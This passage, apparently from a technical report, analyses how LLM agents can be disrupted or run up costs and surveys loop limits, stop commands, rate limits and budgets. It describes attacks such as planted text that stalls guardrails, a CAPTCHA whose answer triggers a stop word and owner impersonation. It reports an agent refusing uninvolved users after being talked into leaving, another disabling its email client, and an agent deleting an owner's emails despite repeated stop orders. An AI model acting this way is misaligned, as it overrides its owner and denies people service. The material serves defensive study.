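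The patch disabled one string, but a stranger can still cause a refusal by emailing other text that a filter judges to violate policy. Anthropic says another Claude model will usually answer a request that one has refused, so an agent program can automatically retry with another model, though the owner may have to pay for the second call.

A provider can also cut off an answer that has already begun. Shapira and colleagues asked Quinn, an agent that ran on Kimi K2.5, about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research on censorship in language models. Its replies repeatedly broke off with "An unknown error occurred". The researchers attribute this to the model's provider, Moonshot AI, which is plausible given the topics, but the error message included no reason. Quinn could still answer a later message in the same conversation, perhaps because the interruption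 depended on what the model was writing rather than on the conversation history.

### Telling the model to stop

A message can also be written to make the model itself abandon its task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five such texts on agents with simulated tools for work such as email, chat and banking. The texts consisted of a request to stop, swearing at the agent, an instruction to solve a CAPTCHA, an instruction to write an offensive email, and a claim that the material was illegal. None was clearly better at disrupting the agent's work than an ordinary injection with instructions for a specific harmful action.

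GPT-4o completed 69 percent of its tasks without an attack and 50 percent with the ordinary injection. An agent can fail a task and still reply, so these figures don't show how often it stopped answering. Some of the failures may come from the benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that AgentDojo sometimes replaces information the agent needs with the injected text. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill, but the file contains the attack instead of the bill.

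With one of the defenses, a detector that screened for injections, GPT-4o completed even fewer tasks under attack, only 21 percent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a similar fall with another attack, from 61 to 32 percent. If a detector withholds everything a tool returns, an outsider could use an obvious injection to keep the agent from reading the legitimate mail returned with it. Detectors can also mistake harmless text for an attack, so these figures don't show how much of the loss an outsider could cause deliberately.

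These results come from models that were current in 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the five texts on models from 2026.

### Stalling the guardrail

A guardrail that must approve every action can stop an agent from answering by taking too long. Such guardrails work through a list of risks before deciding, and Zhou and colleagues exploited this in *From Shield to Target* (June 2026). Their planted text imitates and extends that list, so the guardrail does the extra analysis as part of its normal check.

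The researchers developed the text on a small open guardrail model, repeatedly keeping the variants that produced the longest reasoning. The 13- to 63-fold increases in token use reported earlier came from tests on eight models, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Six earlier attacks lengthened the reasoning of a guardrail on Claude 3.5 Haiku by at most 20 percent. Several of those attacks use unrelated puzzles, which a guardrail tends to inspect rather than solve.

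The delay matters more to a correspondent than the tokens do. In a test with several cooperating agents, one check took 730.8 seconds (over 12 minutes) in the worst case, 148 times the normal duration. On average, hostile text made checks take about eight times as long when it came in a message from another agent and about ten times as long when it came in a tool result.

The delay can also affect people who have nothing to do with the hostile text. When four agents shared one guardrail, a single affected agent made the others wait 113 to 146 seconds and reduced the system's throughput by 23.3 percent.

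The text can keep causing delays if it stays in the context. When a coding agent read it in a project's introductory file, the agent used 25.9 times as many reasoning tokens on average. It also rated some harmless actions as high-risk, which could have blocked them.

An owner can limit how long each check may take, but the program must then either allow or block any action whose check doesn't finish in time. Zhou and colleagues tested a 30-second limit on a web agent with ten shopping tasks. When the program allowed unchecked actions, the agent submitted a payment without review. When the program blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks instead of the five it completed without an attack. Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the blocked actions show that a time limit can badly disrupt the agent's work.

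Zhou and colleagues conclude that either choice lets the attacker win. The choice may be less stark for an email agent, because its program could set aside the one message whose check timed out and handle the next sender's message in a new session. This would fail if the hostile text had already reached a memory file that both sessions used, or if all sessions had to wait for the same guardrail.

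A more capable guardrail might not help either. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable models follow the planted structure more faithfully and so reason for longer. Their web test gives only mixed support. Latency rose by a factor of 27.6 with GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, although a model whose normal checks are longer will tend to show a smaller relative increase.

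### Talked into withdrawing

An agent can also stop helping people because someone persuaded it to. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash publicly posted a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained on Discord. Ash apologized and offered to remove the name, but the researcher dismissed the offer and demanded more.

Ash deleted the researchers' names and other details from its memory files and showed what it had removed. It offered to delete its whole long-term memory file, then refused. The researcher finally told it to leave the server. Ash agreed, and then refused to help other users who had no part in the dispute.

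Shapira and colleagues call this a self-imposed denial of service, although Ash, as described earlier, kept replying after it had announced that it was done. Those users could reach the agent but apparently couldn't get it to do anything for them.

Ash lacked a mute function, a tool the model could call to stop the program from delivering messages from a particular person or channel. Such a tool would also enforce bad decisions. Ash had agreed to leave after being manipulated, so a working mute might have cut off users who weren't involved. It might also have shut out the owner, who ended the episode after more than an hour by telling Ash that it owned the server and could remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash immediately agreed to stay. A safer mute would expire automatically and never apply to the owner.

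An agent with the right permissions can already silence itself. In another case in the study, an agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained confidential information, so it disabled its entire email client. It didn't reliably verify that the information was gone. Unlike Ash's announcements, disabling the client cut off everyone who emailed the agent.

### An owner who could not stop her agent

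In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the agent began deleting messages in her real one.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and killed all its processes, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent later wrote that it had deleted and archived hundreds of emails.

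Yue said the large inbox had triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw summarizes old messages, and the summary had left out her instruction. According to Tom's Hardware, text in the agent's long-term memory file effectively survives compaction, but Yue had given her instruction in the conversation, where it was not protected. A stranger could in principle cause the same loss by filling a conversation with long emails, without mentioning the owner's instructions.

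Yue afterward asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is consistent with her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why Yue's later messages failed to stop it. OpenClaw handles runs in the same session one at a time, so the messages may have waited for the current run to finish. Or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Yue's account doesn't show which happened.

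According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in stop command, a message consisting only of the word "stop". None of the messages in Willison's description consists of that word alone. If the readers were right, Yue could have used the command to stop the agent, but she would have had to know its exact wording while her emails were disappearing.

### A stop command outside the queue

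If a stop command waits behind the current run, it takes effect only after the work it was supposed to stop has ended. The wait could be very long under OpenClaw's default limit of 48 hours. The program should recognize the command as soon as it arrives and end the run without consulting the model, which might misinterpret the command or never act on it if a filter is rejecting the whole conversation.

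Ending the run may not stop an agent completely. Ash's monitoring scripts kept working after the run that created them had finished, so stopping an agent fully would also mean ending its background processes and scheduled jobs. The owner also needs a way to send a stop command when the agent's usual channels have failed. If email is the only way to stop an agent, the owner can't stop it once large attachments have disabled the mailbox.

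A stop command that anyone can use would give strangers another way to shut down the agent. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of Ash, an agent. Ash detected the deception in the original channel, where it could see that the user ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name and began preparing to shut down. The program should check the user ID, because the model may not do so in every conversation.

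The program must also keep stop commands separate from text that the agent reads or writes during a task. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (2024) demonstrates the danger by showing mobile phone agents a CAPTCHA whose answer is the word that the agent's program uses to end a task. When the agent tries to enter the answer, the program treats it as a command and stops. Most of the agents tested were vulnerable. An email agent could have the same fault if its program searched incoming mail for a stop word without checking the sender.

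## Rules for ending a run or a conversation

With a termination rule, the agent's program ends a run or the whole conversation when a set condition holds. Unlike a stop command, the rule works even if the owner doesn't notice that something is wrong. The most common rule stops a run after a fixed number of steps.

### Caps on a single run

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that handles the cycle of model calls and tool calls. The main frameworks let developers cap that cycle, using max_iterations in LangChain, max_turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK, max_iter in CrewAI and the recursion limit in LangGraph. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, LangChain's documentation warns that turning its cap off may cause an infinite loop. In the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, a run that exceeds its cap ends with an error.

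The error stops the run, but the developer still has to decide what happens to the message that started it. Suppose an agent goes through its unread mail at every heartbeat, and one email always leads to a very long run. The run fails at a cap of 20 steps, the email stays unread, and the agent tries it again at the next heartbeat. At 48 heartbeats a day, that email uses 960 steps daily, even though no run exceeds the cap. The program could avoid this by counting failed attempts for each email and setting the email aside for the owner after the second or third.

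### A limit has to cover the path that repeats

A limit prevents an endless loop only if it applies to the path that repeats. Suppose one agent writes a draft and another checks it and sends it back for revision. Capping the writer at ten turns per round ends each round of writing, but the checker can still send the draft back any number of times.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* takes its main example from Bisheng, an open-source project with special code for Moonshot AI's models. The program calls the model and checks the finish reason in the response. If the response requests a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. It leaves the loop when the model finishes for any reason other than a tool request.

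The loop therefore has an exit, and most conversations probably reach it. But when that happens depends on the model's output, and the code sets no maximum number of calls or time limit. Each search also makes the conversation longer, so each call processes more text than the last. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the code leaves only the inner part of the loop and sends the model the same conversation again.

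A cap on the agent might not help, because this loop runs inside the component that LangChain treats as the model. LangChain would probably count all the loop's calls as one step.

NVIDIA's sample code for a virtual assistant has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for a real one and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Anthropic's warning about empty responses from Claude, described in the previous section, suggests that models do sometimes return empty answers. If a model kept returning them, each attempt would lengthen the conversation and add to the bill.

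### Searching 6,549 projects for missing limits

*When Agents Do Not Stop* introduces IAL-SCAN, a program that looks for such faults without running the agent. It first lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to stored text, limits and exits in a project's Python code.

Frameworks can create loops even when the code contains no loop statement. For example, a LangGraph developer can declare that the tool step follows the model step and that the model step follows the tool step. Searching the code for loop statements would miss this loop, so IAL-SCAN includes descriptions of how eight frameworks connect their parts.

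It joins everything it has found into a graph and identifies the cycles. It keeps those that the agent can enter and that repeatedly call a model, use a tool or add to stored text, then checks whether each has a limit. A framework's default cap counts as a limit if it applies to the cycle, but an exit that depends on what the model writes or a tool returns does not. GPT-5.5 then filters out cases that look harmless, and two researchers review the rest.

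The researchers ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 agent projects with at least one star on GitHub. The first stages found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the filter reduced these to 74 reports. The reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9 percent. The other six had a limit that was hard to recognize, such as a counter outside the loop.

Retries without a limit were the most common problem (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). LangGraph and AutoGen projects accounted for 45 of the 68 cases. The reviewers judged that 65 could run up charges or keep the model too busy to serve others, and that 19 could fill the context window. These judgments come from reading the code, so they don't show how often the loops run out of control in practice.

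The 47 projects make up 0.7 percent of the total, but the true share could be higher because IAL-SCAN may have missed faults, which precision does not measure. To look for these, the researchers had OpenAI's Codex examine whole projects and GPT-5.5 examine files one at a time. These methods flagged 239 other places in the code, seven of which contained real faults. IAL-SCAN had therefore found 68 of 75 known faults, or about 91 percent. However, the researchers looked for missed faults only in the 264 projects where IAL-SCAN had already found a candidate, not in the other 6,285.

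The study also deliberately excludes floods of network traffic, prompts that exhaust a model by themselves, and repetition that is pointless only because of what the text means. It would probably also miss a reply loop between agents with different owners, since half of the loop is in someone else's program and each owner's code could look harmless by itself.

### A counter that starts again with every message

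In a reply loop, each incoming message starts a new run, so a per-run step counter resets to zero every time. Suppose an agent with a cap of 20 steps per run answers 500 messages from another agent, using one step to look something up and one to write each reply. The agent takes 1,000 steps in all, 50 times its cap, but no single run takes more than two.

If the fixed material takes 10,000 tokens and each exchange adds 500, as assumed earlier, the agent would process about 135 million input tokens. At $5 per million without caching, this would cost about $674. If the program had ended the conversation after 20 exchanges, the agent would have processed 590,000 tokens, at a cost of just under $3.

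The count therefore has to persist across runs. A count for each thread could do this, but a reply with a new subject line might start a new thread and a new count. A count for each pair of correspondents would survive a change of subject, but it would miss a sender who switched to another address and would rise more slowly if several agents took turns.

The program also needs a rule for resetting the count. Without a reset, a colleague who writes every week would eventually lose access to the agent. A daily reset turns the cap into a rate limit, so two agents could continue at 20 exchanges a day for years. It is safer to pause the conversation at the cap and let the owner decide whether to continue. This takes some of the owner's time, but only for unusually long conversations.

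*When Agents Do Not Stop* recommends that frameworks place limits where the repetition arises and carry them along the whole path. If two agents run on one system, the program can do this by storing a shared count. Agents with different owners have no shared store, but each message could carry the number of automatic replies that came before it. This would require both programs to pass on the correct number.

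### How email handles loops

Each server that handles an email adds a "Received" line to the message's header, the block of technical information above the text, so the number of these lines shows how many times the message has been handled. Klensin (2008), in *RFC 5321*, the standard for sending email, calls counting them an effective, though rarely optimal, way to detect loops. Servers that use this method should normally allow at least 100 lines before rejecting a message. Whatever method they use, servers must be able to detect and stop simple loops. The IETF's *Protocol Action* records the approval of a successor that keeps some of the standard's text.

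Counting header lines can stop a loop in which two mailboxes forward the same email to each other, because the email gains lines on every trip. It doesn't stop two agents that reply to each other. Each reply is a new email with its own header, so the count restarts, just as a step counter restarts with each new run.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, covers programs such as vacation responders. Its first rule is that a responder must not blindly answer every message. It also describes a program that reads mail sent to one address, classifies the contents and chooses a response accordingly. An LLM agent that answers its owner's mail fits this description well, although the rule is much older than such agents.

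The main protection against email loops is a header field called Auto-Submitted. A program should mark its replies "auto-replied" and the emails it sends on a schedule "auto-generated", including those an agent sends because of a heartbeat or cron job. Automatic responders should not answer an email that has either mark. If two agents follow these rules, the first automatic reply ends the exchange.

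An agent that marks its own replies and ignores marked mail has some protection against loops even when the other agent follows only one of these rules. If the other agent marks its replies, the first agent won't answer them, and if it only ignores marked mail, it won't answer the first agent's replies. The loop can continue only when the other agent does neither, which may well be true of a hastily built agent.

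This protection also prevents useful conversations. Two agents that followed it strictly couldn't arrange a meeting, because the second would never answer the first. Moore allows exceptions, such as a responder asking for replies to go to another responder, but it then has to prevent loops itself. An owner who wants agents to negotiate by email therefore needs a count or some other limit.

Moore also recommends limiting how many automatic responses any individual receives in a given period. For notices that the recipient is away or too busy, the same response should go to the same sender at most once in several days, with seven days as the default. The limit on repeats works well for vacation messages because they are all alike, but it wouldn't stop an agent, which writes a different answer each time.

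Forged addresses weaken all of these measures. Someone could send an agent an unmarked email that appears to come from a second agent, and the two could start answering each other even though neither owner had written anything. Moore accepts that the recommendations can limit the damage but can't entirely prevent attacks on a responder that answers people without authenticating them.

### Bots that answer other bots

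Chat platforms can have better information than email servers because they know which accounts are bots. On Telegram, bots normally don't receive each other's messages, but according to Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, developers can turn on a mode that allows it. In a private chat, both bots must have the mode on. In a group, only one needs it, provided the message addresses the other bot by a command or replies directly to it.

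Leaving the mode off therefore does not completely shut an owner off from other bots. Requiring a direct reply also does little to stop a reply loop, because every message in the loop can be a direct reply. Telegram warns of infinite loops and requires bots that use the feature to end their exchanges predictably. It recommends safeguards that the developer has to build: discarding repeated messages, limiting the rate for each chat and bot, and setting a maximum depth and a time limit, both overall and for each pair.

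On Discord and Slack, OpenClaw accepts messages from other bots by default, subject to its usual rules on mentions and access. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* describes a guard that uses the platforms' labels to recognize bots. The guard counts messages in both directions between each pair of bots. If a pair exceeds 20 messages in 60 seconds, OpenClaw suppresses messages between them for the next 60 seconds.

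The short pause can end a fast loop because OpenClaw drops the suppressed turn instead of saving it for later. If each agent writes only in reply to the other, one dropped turn stops both. A person, a scheduled run or another bot could start the loop again.

A slow loop never triggers the guard. Two agents that each take five seconds to reply exchange 12 messages a minute, well within the limit, and could reach 17,280 a day. Ash and Flux would also have stayed below the limit at the earlier estimate of 240 messages in an hour, or four a minute. OpenClaw once described the guard as preventing two bots from replying to each other indefinitely, but now claims only that it limits rapid exchanges, which is more accurate.

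OpenClaw's method of counting messages creates other gaps. It keeps a separate count for each pair in each chat, so a pair can get a new allowance by changing chats, though not by changing topics within a Telegram forum chat. Three agents that pass messages in a circle form three pairs and can send up to 60 messages a minute. Messages between two Telegram bots that post only in the name of a channel aren't counted at all, because they don't identify a bot as the author. The guard supports only chat platforms, so it doesn't protect email agents.

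OpenClaw uses a stricter rule when several of its own agents discuss one incoming message in a group. The discussion ends after four rounds or 32 turns in total, whichever comes first, where a turn is one agent's run. It ends earlier if every agent passes. This effectively limits the discussion because the count is tied to the original message, so new runs don't reset it. However, a single turn can produce several chat messages, which the rule doesn't count.

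A copy of OpenClaw's documentation in the openskynet project describes a turn limit for direct exchanges between two agents on the same system. The limit can be set from zero to five, and the default is five. The copy may not match OpenClaw's current settings. Either agent can end the exchange sooner by returning a fixed phrase, and the agent that received the request can return another phrase to avoid posting a final message. The turn limit ends the exchange even if neither agent uses the phrase for ending it.

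Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a related protection for messages between sessions on one machine. According to Anthropic, it refuses further messages to a session after a rapid burst, and it won't let a session message itself under its own name.

### Detecting a loop while it is running

A loop detector, unlike a cap, is meant to end only the runs that have stopped making progress, so it can act before the agent reaches a high cap. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes an earlier version of such a detector, which kept a list of the agent's last 30 tool calls and looked for patterns in it.

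The simplest pattern is repeated calls to the same tool with the same inputs. The program issued a warning after ten such calls, and after 20 it blocked the next one if the results had also been identical. It also checked for two calls that alternated without progress, such as opening a file and then listing its folder, and it monitored tools that check on a background process. It blocked an agent that had called a nonexistent tool ten times, and it set a limit of 30 calls without progress across all the patterns.

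To check whether a command had produced the same result again, the detector compared its output, its exit code and whether it had timed out. It ignored the process number and duration, because these change every time, even when a command fails in the same way 20 times, and comparing them would make the detector miss many loops. For sent messages, it ignored the message's ID and the time.

A separate guard checked for loops that continue after compaction. The summary may omit what the agent has already tried, so the agent tries it again and fills the context again. If the agent made the same call with the same result three times just after a compaction, the program ended the run.

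In that version, the main detector was off by default, and OpenClaw advised owners to turn it on for smaller models because the leading models rarely needed it. The guard after compaction was on unless the owner disabled the whole feature. According to newer documentation, the guard against repeated calls is on by default, and OpenClaw has removed the separate threshold settings. The guard can add a note or stop the run. A note may not end the run, because the model can ignore it.

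Such a detector can stop legitimate work such as polling. Suppose an owner asks an agent to check a parcel's status every five minutes, and the agent does this within a single run. While the status remains "in transit", every call and result is the same. Under the old thresholds, the detector would issue a warning after the tenth check. After the twentieth, about an hour and a half after the first, it would block further checks, even though the parcel might still arrive that afternoon.

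If the tracking page also shows the current time, each result differs and the detector won't block the checks. The owner would avoid a false alarm, but the detector would also miss a pointless loop whose results kept changing. Ash's second monitoring task had this problem, because the timestamp in the file was meant to change at every check. Ash also used background scripts, so the detector would have registered only the calls that started them, not the endless checking that followed.

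Scheduled polling avoids the false alarm in another way. The earlier version of the detector counted calls only within one run, so that scheduled runs wouldn't inherit old counts. A cron job that checked the parcel once per run could continue for months without reaching even the first threshold. A cap on steps has the same weakness. A reply loop between agents would also go unnoticed, even if the text never changed, because each agent might send only one message per run.

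A detector that requires identical calls can also make the opposite error and miss a loop because the agent rephrases its searches. An agent looking for an invoice that doesn't exist may search for "June invoice", then "invoice for June", then the supplier's name and the month. Every search finds nothing, but the inputs differ. A detector that ignored the inputs and reacted to 20 empty results in a row would also stop an agent that was checking 20 customers for unpaid bills and finding that they had all paid.

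OpenClaw acknowledged that false alarms could occur but gave no rate. It suggested raising the thresholds or turning off the test responsible. An agent that does a lot of monitoring needs higher thresholds, or an expiry date for each monitoring task instead of a detector, while an agent that only answers questions can have much lower thresholds.

Another program could use a language model to check whether the agent is still making progress. The model might recognize that three differently worded searches are the same search, and allow for a parcel that takes all day to arrive. Checking after every step would roughly double the number of model calls. A check every 20 steps would add only 5 percent, but a loop could then run for up to 20 steps before the next check.

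IAL-SCAN's last filter offers some evidence about this kind of judgment, although it concerns code and not live conversations. The researchers gave the same 340 candidates to four models. GPT-5.5 kept 74, including all 68 confirmed faults. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 78, including 54 of the confirmed faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 131, including 47, and GPT-5.4 mini kept 136, including 41. GPT-5.4 mini missed 40 percent of the confirmed faults while keeping almost twice as many candidates as GPT-5.5.

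The comparison favors GPT-5.5, because the researchers had confirmed the 68 faults by reviewing the reports that this model let through. When they repeated the whole procedure twice with the same model and settings, the filter kept only 64 and then 60 of them. An occasional miss matters less in a live conversation, because a judge that misses a loop at one check may catch it at the next. But the judge also has to read text from outsiders, who may try to persuade it that the work should continue. If they succeeded, a fixed cap on the conversation would still apply.

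## Limits on senders, messages, storage and spending

A termination rule ends work that has already started. An owner can also limit how much work other people can start, how much data they can make the agent store and how much the agent can spend on their requests.

### Who can start a run

A message uses almost no resources if the program drops it before the model reads it. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages. Under pairing, the default, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the program ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. An allowlist blocks everyone the owner hasn't listed, without sending them a code. The owner can also turn direct messages off, or open them to anyone by adding a wildcard to the allowlist.

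In a group, the program first checks whether the owner allows that group and sender, then whether the message mentions the agent. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but an unlisted sender who replies still fails the first check. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels have similar defaults, although a few trust every member of a workspace.

People who can't start a run may still get text into the model's context. By default, the model receives quoted messages and thread history regardless of who wrote them. An unlisted member of a group could post several very long messages and wait for a colleague to mention the agent, and the owner would pay for the model to read them. An optional setting removes text from unlisted people.

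Direct messages from different people also share one session by default, which is convenient for an owner who writes from several devices. If other people can write too, one person's long messages or slow runs affect everyone. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender in that case.

### The maintainers' objection to *Agents of Chaos*

OpenClaw's maintainers object that *Agents of Chaos* exposed a personal assistant to people it was never meant to serve. OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, quotes a maintainer named Vignesh, who calls it disingenuous to set up an application in ways it isn't meant for and then claim to have tested its security. The site also reports a complaint that the study didn't compare OpenClaw with similar systems.

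OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, argues more generally in *State of the Claw* that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, and he disputes demonstrations that ignore OpenClaw's recommendations. The organizer's summary of the talk doesn't name *Agents of Chaos*, but a separate set of notes, *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw*, lists a critique of that study for ignoring documented security advice. *OpenClaw Is Not A Bus*, a newsletter from a company that hosts OpenClaw agents, reports that Steinberger closed about 20 vulnerability reports because they assumed hostile users sharing one system.

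The documentation supports the maintainers' account of OpenClaw's intended use. In May 2026, OpenClaw described a "single-user, personal-assistant model". The *Security trust model* now also allows "a mutually trusting team", but still excludes users who may attack one another. It warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools.

Shapira and colleagues explain on their website that their agents were instructed to help any researcher who asked. The objection is convincing if someone presents the study as a test of the recommended setup, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the failures, because owners can make the same mistake. OpenClaw itself describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

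The objection also doesn't solve the problem of email, because an allowlist would keep an agent from answering new customers. Steinberger says that stronger models have become better at handling a single email or web page when the program marks it as untrusted. But he accepts that repeated, unrestricted contact can still give attackers opportunities.

OpenClaw doesn't act on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around its access rules, authentication or sandbox, so it probably wouldn't act on a report that a stranger's email had run up the bill. Approving only trusted senders doesn't solve the problem, because a trusted colleague's agent can still get into a reply loop.

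### What a rate limit guarantees

OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* lists limits on connections, failed logins and administrative changes such as installing plugins. It lists none on messages from approved chat senders or on spending. The list omits OpenClaw's guard against rapid exchanges between bots, so it may omit other limits too.

One common way to limit messages is a token bucket. The bucket holds permits, which programmers call tokens although they have nothing to do with the tokens a model reads. It starts with b permits and gains r new ones an hour until it is full again. Each message uses one permit, and a message that arrives when the bucket is empty has to wait or is lost. Over t hours, senders can use the b permits that were there at the start and at most r·t new ones, so the number of messages that pass is at most

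b + r·t.

With b = 5 and r = 10, a sender can get five messages through at once, but no more than 5 + 10 × 24 = 245 in a day.

This limits the number of messages but not the cost of handling each one. In the earlier cost example, an ordinary run cost $0.23, and a run with a long email, longer outputs and extra calls cost $2.70. At 245 runs a day, the owner would pay about $56 a day if every run were ordinary and $662 if every run were the expensive kind, under the same rate limit. To limit spending as well, the program needs a maximum cost per run, c. Message-triggered runs then cost at most c·(b + r·t) in total.

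This calculation excludes runs that start without a message, such as heartbeats. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, 48 heartbeats with the full conversation history cost $24 a day, even if nobody sends a message.

The program also has to handle messages above the limit. If it drops them, people may wait for answers that never come. If it queues them, a flood of 100 messages an hour leaves 715 waiting after eight hours, and the next person to write would wait about three days.

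Restarts can weaken a limit too. OpenClaw keeps its counters in memory, so replacing the Gateway process clears most of them. Losing a count of failed logins does little harm, but a daily count of messages or spending should survive a restart, or every crash would give senders a new allowance.

### One limit for everyone or one for each sender

If all senders share one limit, a single sender can use it up. Suppose the limit is ten messages an hour, one person sends 1,000 an hour and a colleague sends one. If the program drops the excess and the messages arrive at random times, the colleague's message has about a 1 percent chance of getting through. This happens even if the model obeys none of the messages in the flood.

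Separate limits for each sender prevent anyone else from using up the colleague's allowance. But an attacker who can create new addresses gets a new allowance with each one. With a limit of 245 messages a day per address, 1,000 addresses could send 245,000 a day. The owner can add a shared limit, but the attacker's addresses can use that up and shut everyone out again.

It helps to set a separate allowance for people the owner already knows. For example, all new addresses could share five messages an hour, while each approved correspondent has ten. A flood from new addresses would then block other new senders, including genuine customers, but wouldn't affect anyone the owner has approved.

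OpenClaw allows three pending pairing requests for each channel account and ignores further ones until the owner approves a pending request or one expires after an hour. A sender with three accounts could probably keep renewing their requests and leave little room for genuine newcomers, but people already approved could still send messages.

A limit for each sender also depends on recognizing when two identities belong to the same sender. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, records a fault in how OpenClaw limited failed logins through webhooks, the addresses where other programs deliver events. OpenClaw counted two written forms of the same internet address as two clients, so an attacker using both could make 40 attempts a minute instead of 20. The entry lists a patch for February 2026. An email agent has a similar problem when one person can write from several aliases.

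A limit that treats many people as one sender can block people who did not cause the excess traffic. Everyone on a shared office or conference network may appear to have the same internet address. OpenClaw allows 128 unauthenticated connections from one address at a time so that 100 people at the same venue can connect together. If an email agent applied one limit to a company's whole domain, one employee's faulty agent could use up the allowance for every colleague.

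AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets customers set multiple rate limits on its gateway for agents, and a request has to pass all of them. Customers can't set a limit higher than AWS's own.

### Outgoing messages and stored files

An agent also needs a limit on how many emails it sends. Suppose a provider allows 500 emails a day. An agent that sends six a minute in an exchange with another agent would reach that limit in about 83 minutes. A lower limit on the agent alone would leave some of the allowance for an owner who uses the same account.

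A limit for each conversation may not be enough. OpenClaw warns that an agent with the message tool can by default send to other conversations and other chat services. A request in one chat could therefore produce messages in many others without exceeding the limit in any of them. The owner can confine the agent to the current conversation or service, or set one limit for all its outgoing messages.

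Storage needs separate limits because one message can contain a very large file. At 245 emails a day with 10 megabytes of attachments each, the agent would save 2.45 gigabytes daily and fill a 20-gigabyte disk in just over eight days. Refusing to save attachments above 1 megabyte would keep these attachments off the disk, but it would also prevent the agent from saving a large contract that the owner needed.

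That rule protects the agent's disk but not its mailbox, which receives an email before the agent's program can reject it. Limiting how often the agent ran might have made no difference in the test where about ten large messages disabled email. The provider would have to reject the attachments, or the program would have to delete them before the mailbox filled up. Giving the agent a separate mailbox would at least keep excess messages out of the owner's mail.

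Memory files need a limit for each correspondent as well. If an OpenClaw agent kept notes on everyone in its long-term memory file and added 2 kilobytes per exchange, one stranger could fill the 20,000 characters loaded into the model's context by default in about ten exchanges. The program would still save later notes about other people, but they would be left out of the context unless the model looked them up. With a separate file for each person, a stranger could crowd out only the notes about their own conversations.

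### Budgets for runs, senders, days and accounts

A budget caps total tokens or money, so it also limits expensive runs that a rate limit would allow. A single budget is rarely enough, so the table shows how four could work together, using example amounts.

| Budget | What it limits | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 per run | One long or expensive run | The number of runs: 245 would cost up to $122.50 |
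| $2 a day per sender | One persistent correspondent | The number of addresses: 100 would cost up to $200 |
| $10 a day for all strangers | A flood from new addresses | Approved senders, scheduled runs and the owner's own tasks |
| $40 a day for the account | All spending on the agent | The length of an outage once the money runs out |

Existing products offer several of these limits. An agent tool from Docker can limit the money, tokens and time a run uses, and its display changes color as the run approaches a limit. Companies that run Anthropic's gateway for Claude's apps can set daily, weekly and monthly caps for each developer. When a developer reaches a cap, the refusal includes the reset time.

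Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* covers an agent that works in Slack channels. The organization pays for the agent's work, even when the request comes from a colleague without a Claude account. It can set a monthly limit and a separate limit for each channel. The agent reads a channel, decides whether to answer and gives short replies from existing knowledge for free, so a large number of messages costs nothing unless the agent starts a longer piece of work. When spending reaches a limit, the agent stops and tells the person who made the request. A separate rate limit may also pause the agent for a few seconds, and raising the spending limit doesn't prevent this.

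Organizations on invoiced enterprise plans have no limit on this spending unless they set one, while those on team plans have to buy credit before the agent will answer in channels.

The length of the budget period determines how long an outage can last. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace. Once a workspace reaches its cap, Mistral rejects requests until the next billing period or until the customer raises the cap. A sender whose messages cost $2.70 each could exhaust a $300 cap with 112 messages. Sending them would take less than 11 hours under the rate limit above. A daily cap of $10 would run out after four such messages, but the agent would be available again the next day.

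Caps that reset at a fixed time also allow a burst around the reset. A sender with a $10 daily cap could spend $20 in a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A bucket that refilled gradually with money instead of permits would prevent this.

### When the card pays automatically

Automatic top-ups remove the protection of a cap, as they did for Albergotti. Lichtenberg (August 2026) reported in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend coding session had cost him $1,000. His account charged his card in increments of $1,000 without asking him.

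Mint adds that Jenkins had been using Claude to write and debug code remotely. Many of his employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had either exempted himself or never had a limit. He attributed some of the spending to the agent's mistakes and to letting it drift from the original task. Nobody outside the company appears to have been involved, and it is unclear from either account whether the agent was in a loop.

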